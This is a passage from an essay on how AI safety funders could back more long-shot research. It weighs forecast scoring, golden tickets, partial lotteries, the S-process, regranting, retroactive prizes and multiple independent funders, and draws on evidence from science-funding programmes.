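The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as staff expected. Staff thought just eight events were more than 90% likely, and only a little over half of those happened. Forecasts of 10% or less, which matter more for long shots, averaged 6%, and 12% of those events happened, though there may have been as few as 40 such forecasts.

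Staff were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. They scored 0.037 on a measure of this ability that runs from 0 to 0.25. Most forecasts took only seconds or minutes, so more effort might have helped. The grantmaker who wrote a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true. They could have chosen easy questions or judged ambiguous results generously, perhaps without noticing.

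GiveWell has tried something similar. It collected 660 forecasts about grants from 2021 to 2023 and checked the 198 that had results. It thought its score was reasonable but saw plenty of room for improvement.

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would close its Forecasting Fund, which supported outside work on forecasting, and it has since done so. It says its grantmakers still make forecasts internally, but it doesn't seem to have published a newer review of their accuracy.

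### What forecasts can and can't reveal

Forecasts appeal to a funder that wants more long shots because they help it distinguish a failed grant from poor judgement. If a grantmaker gives a project a 6% chance and it fails, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0036, where 0 is perfect. Grantmakers also get the best expected score by stating their honest probability, so exaggerating should worsen their scores on average.

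For long shots, however, the penalty is tiny. Suppose a grantmaker gives every project a 6% chance of success when the true figure is 1%. On average, this worsens the score by only 0.0025 per forecast, which is too little to distinguish from noise, even though the grants are worth only a sixth of what the grantmaker claimed. The Brier score is therefore least sensitive to the mistake that matters most, because a small error in a low probability can make a terrible grant look excellent.

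Comparing grantmakers by their raw scores would also be misleading, because long shots are easier to score well on. A grantmaker can predict that they will fail and nearly always be right. Someone who correctly gives safe grants an 80% chance of success will average 0.16, while someone who correctly gives long shots a 6% chance will average about 0.06, a better (lower) score, without being a better forecaster.

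The results may also arrive too late to be useful. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, often because they were too vague to check. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were for four or more years ahead. Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy at longer ranges, but staff may have avoided the distant questions that seemed hardest.

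Grantmakers can avoid some of this by forecasting intermediate events. One of Prieto's example forecasts was a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A grantmaker funding a proof might forecast whether the team will settle on a definition that two named specialists accept, or find an obstacle that rules out the main approach. These forecasts can show whether the grantmaker understands the project, but not whether it will make AI safer. But if a manager turns the forecasts into targets, grantmakers will choose projects with predictable milestones.

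If a manager approves grants partly because of the forecast probabilities, the grantmaker has a reason to inflate them, and the penalty for doing so may come years later. A separate forecast from a colleague who doesn't stand to gain from the grant would provide a check, as would having someone other than the grantmaker score the results.

To reduce outcome bias, a funder could ask specialists to grade old grant proposals and the reasons for funding them, without telling the specialists how the projects turned out. In a small field, it is difficult to find specialists who haven't already heard the results. They might also share the grantmaker's blind spots. A grantmaker could then earn high marks for years with careful arguments for an agenda that was never going to work, and a long run of failures would no longer count as a warning sign.

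## Changing who chooses the grants

A funder can also change who chooses the grants without changing how it judges its grantmakers. An outside reviewer could overrule a panel, a lottery could settle close decisions, or a buyer could pay for research only after it has succeeded. Each arrangement makes a failed grant less damaging to any one employee's reputation. Most of the evidence comes from science funders, because AI safety funders have measured very little of what they have tried.

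### Golden tickets

A golden ticket works like the champion rule in venture capital, except that each reviewer usually gets only one per round. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used golden tickets since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a programme for ideas that have great potential but little chance of success. Three members of an international panel of 21 score each proposal separately, without seeing the applicant's name. Each panel member can also cast one "decisive vote", and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one, according to its *Villum Experiment selection process*. Foundation staff then check the leading applicants' CVs, and the board makes the final decision.

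The programme funded 52 projects in 2025 (Svennevig, 2025, *Villum Experiment Grants Awarded to Two NAT Researchers*), so decisive votes could have accounted for at most 40% of them. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that they accounted for 31% in one round. It is unclear how many of those projects would have won on their scores anyway.

A reviewer with a ticket doesn't have to win over colleagues, and the funder's staff can point to an expert who wanted the project. But the ticket makes that reviewer solely responsible. In the example of Ana and Ben, being wrong alone damaged Ben's reputation far more than being wrong along with others. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, warns that reviewers may leave tickets unused to avoid that risk. Villum's panel members probably have less to fear, since they don't deliberate and presumably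 don't depend on the foundation for a job.

Reviewers can also waste tickets. If they use them before seeing other people's scores, some tickets will go to proposals that would have won funding anyway. If they wait until after a discussion, they may not dare to use them once they learn that everyone else dislikes the project. A funder could avoid both problems by asking each reviewer to rank a few favourites before any discussion, then applying the ticket to the highest-ranked one whose scores are too low for funding.

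It would take a long time to find out whether tickets work for extreme long shots. If all 21 panel members chose projects with a 2% chance of success, the panel could expect one success every two or three rounds.

### A test on rejected papers

Nobody seems to have compared the projects that golden tickets fund with those the same money would otherwise have supported. NSF's 2027 budget request proposes golden-ticket trials, and the agency says its new Office of Metascience will expand initiatives that work and end those that don't.

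*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea indirectly, using 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers, so Wang could work out which ones each of several rules would have rescued, and how often other researchers cited them over the next two years. For each year, every rule rescued the same number of papers, equal to 10% of those ICLR accepted.

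Wang imitated a golden ticket by looking for papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. This "minority support" rule ranked papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. The table compares each rule with picking rejected papers at random, measured in citation percentiles (a paper's rank by citations among that year's submissions).

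| Rule for rescuing papers | Gain over a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | −1.1 points | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by average score beat minority support by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. In a separate comparison of papers with the same average score, those that at least one reviewer rated good enough to accept received about as many citations as the rest.

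Choosing papers by their highest single score may be closer to how reviewers would use golden tickets, since a reviewer would probably use one on a favourite paper whether or not a colleague also quite liked it. The highest score did nearly as well as the average, but its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average score. A very high score seems to have been useful mainly because papers with one tended to do well with the other reviewers too.

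A funder that wanted more citations from a few extra grants should therefore probably fund the next proposals in its existing ranking. That might not produce more breakthroughs, though. Suppose one rule picks ten papers that all reach the 55th percentile, while another picks nine at the 45th and one that transforms its field. The first rule has the higher average, 55 against about 50.5, because a percentile can't exceed 100, however important the paper. Wang acknowledges that the study doesn't settle how minority support performs for the rarest successes.

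ICLR's reviewers were also judging finished papers. Researchers seldom submit a paper about a proof they failed to find, so the reviewers weren't deciding whether to back an attempt that might fail. Citation counts over two years favour busy subjects over a theory that few people yet understand, and Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers. Finally, reviewers can give as many high scores as they like, while someone with a single ticket might choose more carefully or draw on knowledge that doesn't show up in a score.

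### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, experts remove the weak proposals and a random draw chooses among the rest. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives up to about €175,000 for two years of unconventional research, combines a draw with ordinary selection. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, describe the steps:

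1. Two board members score each anonymous proposal. Most low-scoring ones go no further, but jury members can pick up those on which the two scores differ widely.
2. An international jury decides which proposals are worth funding and recommends some for immediate funding.
3. The board draws a similar number of winners from the remaining worthy proposals, using sealed letters.
4. Winners learn that they have a grant, but not whether the jury or the draw chose them.

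When a lottery chooses among proposals that pass a quality bar, no individual grantmaker has picked the projects that later fail. But someone still has to set the bar, and a cautious grantmaker can set it so that long shots don't pass.

Even with a fair bar, a draw only reproduces, on average, the mix of proposals that pass it. Suppose 45 incremental projects and 5 long shots pass, with the expected values of 8 and 20 units from the first example. A cautious grantmaker making ten grants would choose only incremental projects, worth 80 units. A draw would include one long shot on average, raising the expected total to 92, but a grantmaker who simply wanted the most valuable grants would fund all five long shots and five incremental projects, for 140.

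The argument for a lottery is stronger when experts can't tell which proposals are best. Wang cites Australian research in which 59% of 620 successful grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tested experts' judgment more directly between 2013 and 2021. *To fund or not to fund?* explains that its jury rejected poor proposals and chose its favourites, then a lottery gave the other good ones a second chance. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jury's choices and the lottery's winners did not differ in their numbers of publications and patent applications. The jury may have been unable to rank good proposals usefully, or its favourites may have had strengths that these measures missed.

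The Austrian results are harder to interpret. Citations to work by 1000 Ideas grant holders varied more than citations to work under the fund's standard grants, which fits a riskier portfolio. But 1000 Ideas also has smaller grants, anonymous proposals and an explicit tolerance of failure, so the draw may not explain the difference. In a survey, 57% of applicants whom the jury funded outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The gap between the first two groups could be chance, since they had only 30 and 39 people, but it gives no sign that this jury was avoiding risk.

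Vingre and colleagues also report that applicants with more novel past work did better under the lottery. A fair draw can't favour novelty, so this result probably reflects chance or how they set up the comparison.

Between a fifth and a quarter of Austrian grant holders said their project hadn't worked as planned, judging by the evaluation and Vingre's article *Funding high-risk research*. That failure rate is low for a programme meant to take large risks, and much lower than that of projects that fail 98% of the time.

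Lotteries seem to do more to change who applies. After the British Academy introduced a draw for small humanities and social science grants in 2022, applications rose by about 70%, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%. About 60% of applicants pass the academy's quality bar. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how the research turned out, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

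There is less evidence that a draw changes what people propose. Only 48% of unsuccessful Austrian applicants said they knew about the draw when they applied, and few said it had influenced their proposal. The Villum Experiment now draws lots at the start of the process instead. In 2025 it received 1,207 short expressions of interest and chose 350 at random to submit full proposals, according to Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*. This saves reviewers time, but it discards ideas regardless of quality and does not protect the people who choose among the rest.

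Using a lottery could itself harm a grantmaker's reputation. About half of the Austrian applicants associated lotteries with a higher risk of funding poor projects, and a donor might question paying an expert to choose grants at random. Panels can also be reluctant to use lotteries. Swiss National Science Foundation panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*.

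An AI safety funder could try a lottery without much risk. The UK's Alignment Project could have chosen 30 of its 60 winners outright and drawn the other 30 at random from the rest of its shortlist. A lottery would suit small first grants better than funding like Resolution's $160 million, because there is no pool of similar proposals to draw from at that scale.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process lets each recommender direct money without the others' agreement. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar given to a proposal would do and how quickly the benefit of additional dollars would fall. Software uses these estimates to work out the order in which each recommender would fund the proposals.

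Suppose Ana, Ben and a third recommender, Cara, each direct $100,000, and four projects each need exactly that much. The table shows how valuable they think each project is per dollar.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Monitoring study | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Benchmark | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Survey of researchers | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

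A committee that ranked projects by their average score would reject the theory project and fund the other three. In the S-process, Ana funds the theory project and Ben funds the monitoring study. Cara sees that the monitoring study already has its money, so she funds the benchmark. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone likes, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*.

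The donor then decides how much money each recommender will direct. The software shows which grants would result, and the donor can change the amounts until satisfied. In 2024 the donor could also rely on a simulated "mean recommender" whose opinions were the average of everyone's, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In the example, relying on the mean recommender alone would bring back the committee's choices. The donor can also adjust individual grants.

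Ana's reputation still matters because the donor has the final say. If the donor finds her reasoning unconvincing and gives her no money to direct, the theory project loses its funding. Ana knows this when she ranks the projects, so if she wants influence, she has a reason to put one that is easier to defend at the top. Outcome bias can't affect how the donor judges her, because no results exist yet, but she faces the problem Prat described, in which an overseer sees choices but not their results.

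On the other hand, a donor who has looked at the theory project and paid for it anyway shares responsibility for the choice. Donors in this process also see proposals that an adviser might have kept from them. Habryka told Chen he expects Anthropic employees to discover that advisers never showed them many grants for fear the employees would find the grants weird.

Habryka also wants the donor to go last because recommenders can game the process. If Ana expects Ben to pay for the monitoring study, she can rank it low and save her money for something else. A donor could keep this check and still protect unusual choices by promising each recommender a minimum amount before reading any rankings. But donors would then lose part of what Habryka considers the main attraction, knowing where their money will go before they commit it.

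### Speculation grants

Speculators at the same fund can make grants without waiting for the donor. The program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and $4 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, and its total budget has since grown to roughly $20 million. Habryka said that a project needs a speculation grant to be eligible for the main round, so one enthusiastic Speculator can bring a strange proposal before the full panel.

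Reputation matters again when the next annual panel rates the Speculators' grants. A commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* asked about an extremely risky grant with a 10% chance of looking far better by then. If the panel would rate a success at $10 per dollar spent and a failure at $0, the average rating is $1. Because the reward increases linearly with the rating, this grant adds as much to the Speculator's budget on average as one certain to be rated at $1.

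That can work only if the panel is willing to rate a project as ten times as valuable per dollar as the best option in the current round, and if the project shows promise within a year.

### Regranting

Manifund's regrantors, who don't need a committee's approval, have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the cycle that ended in mid-2026, they gave about $2 million in 146 grants, averaging roughly $14,000.

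Some of their choices would probably have puzzled a committee. Three regrantors gave $80,000 for research on acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate may still influence one another by predicting each other's choices. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on "standalone world-models". Gavin Leech and Austin Chen gave $100,000 for a feature film about humans gradually losing power to AI. Together, the three projects received about 11% of the cycle's money.

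Much of the rest went to well-known groups. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, and four gave a total of $135,000 to Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. In March 2026, four regrantors gave $10,000 each to Transluce, an AI oversight group. They may have decided independently, but regrantors can read one another's public comments, so some may have copied others.

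These figures don't show whether regrantors chose stranger projects than a committee would have, because no committee considered the same proposals. Several regrantors did say they were filling gaps. Larsen wrote that Lightcone couldn't get money from many of the usual funders, and Neel Nanda thought existing funders had missed a blogging fellowship. But a project can be hard to fund even if it is likely to succeed, and the fellowship seemed likely to produce the blog posts it was meant to support.

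Delegation can also lead to fairly conventional research. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page lists projects by expert-nominated researchers, including automated attacks on language models and defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The experts may have thought this was the best work available.

Manifund publicly names the regrantor beside every grant, so regrantors can still be blamed for their choices. They may fear blame less because many have other careers, but those careers also create conflicts of interest. One supporter of Lightcone disclosed that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone. A committee might have asked someone else to decide, whereas regranting relies more on the individual's honesty and on readers noticing conflicts.

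A fairer comparison would give a committee and a group of several regrantors the same 50 proposals and the same total budget. Specialists who didn't know which group had chosen which projects could then estimate each project's chance of success and its value.

### Paying after success

With a prize or retroactive grant, a funder pays for research after seeing the result. A grantmaker who pays only for successes has no failed projects to explain. Researchers may also take more risks, as the model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* suggests.

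Somebody still has to pay for the attempt. If a project costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of success, the reward must be $5 million for the researcher to break even on average. Most researchers can't afford to lose $100,000. Investors could pay for the work in return for a share of any reward, and spread their money over many projects. If they wanted a return of 10% a year and the result took ten years, the reward would have to be about $13 million. Some donors might balk at paying that much for work that cost $100,000, even though the reward has to cover 49 failures for every success.

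Reputational incentives can also return through the investors, because professionals who manage other people's money may want quick results for the same reasons young venture firms do. Investors also lose only what they put in if a project causes harm, so large rewards can attract money to dangerous projects as well as promising ones. This matters less for a mathematical proof than for an attempt to build a more capable AI system.

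The blog Astral Codex Ten tried to create such a market. It planned to let people buy "impact shares" in projects that its grants programme had turned down, with any profits going to charity. It had five potential buyers for successful projects, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the announcement quoted on the wiki page *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. There seems to be no published evaluation of how the market affected AI safety research. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, which shows investors that a buyer may no longer exist by the time a ten-year project produces its result.

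Retroactive payments in AI safety have otherwise been small. One of Manifund's regrantors paid about $1,000 towards a researcher's poster presentation at a workshop. Habryka told Chen that a team he had worked with made no money from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the future of AI. He thought paying writers in proportion to their influence could make a big difference, but that asking anyone to rely on such payments now would be very speculative.

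In alignment theory, a buyer may also fail to recognise success. A prize for proving a stated theorem is easy to judge, but someone must first choose a theorem that matters for real systems. A prize for making AI safer would leave the judges with the same uncertainty that grantmakers face today.

### Hiding names

Villum and the Austrian fund hide applicants' names from the experts who score their proposals. Reviewers therefore can't protect themselves by choosing famous people, which could help an unknown researcher with a plan as good as Resolution's. But they also lose useful information about whether the team can do the work. In a small field, reviewers may still guess who the applicants are. One Austrian reviewer, who said that only seven other people could do the same kind of research, had guessed one applicant's identity correctly and another's wrongly. Many alignment researchers would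 be just as easy to recognise.

Hiding the grantmaker's name from the overseer would more directly prevent grant results from affecting the grantmaker's reputation, but it would also make it hard to reward good judgement or notice that someone was funding their friends. As a compromise, a funder could report only the combined record of a team of five. One member's failed long shot would then do little damage to anyone's reputation. But members would also get only a fifth of the credit for their own careful work, so the team would need some other way to deal with a member who stopped trying.

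### Several independent funders

A researcher needs only one funder to say yes. If each funder has a 20% chance of backing a good long shot, and five funders decide independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will back it. Having more funders can therefore help even if each is as cautious as before. Parr and colleagues argue that science benefits from funders with different priorities, tolerance for risk and time horizons.

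Having more funders also gives a bad project more chances to find money. If five funders each independently have a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one will do so is 23%. Funding a proof attempt that fails mostly wastes money, but funders have a better reason to consult one another first when a project could cause wider damage.

The new money from Anthropic's founders and employees could create more independent funders, but only if the donors choose different advisers. Chen had the impression that employees who could already sell shares planned to give mostly through Longview Philanthropy. Habryka claimed that Longview has had to choose grants that look credible and are easy to understand, though he was promoting a competing system. If hundreds of new donors all follow the same adviser, a researcher whom that adviser rejects will have few more funders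 to turn to than before.
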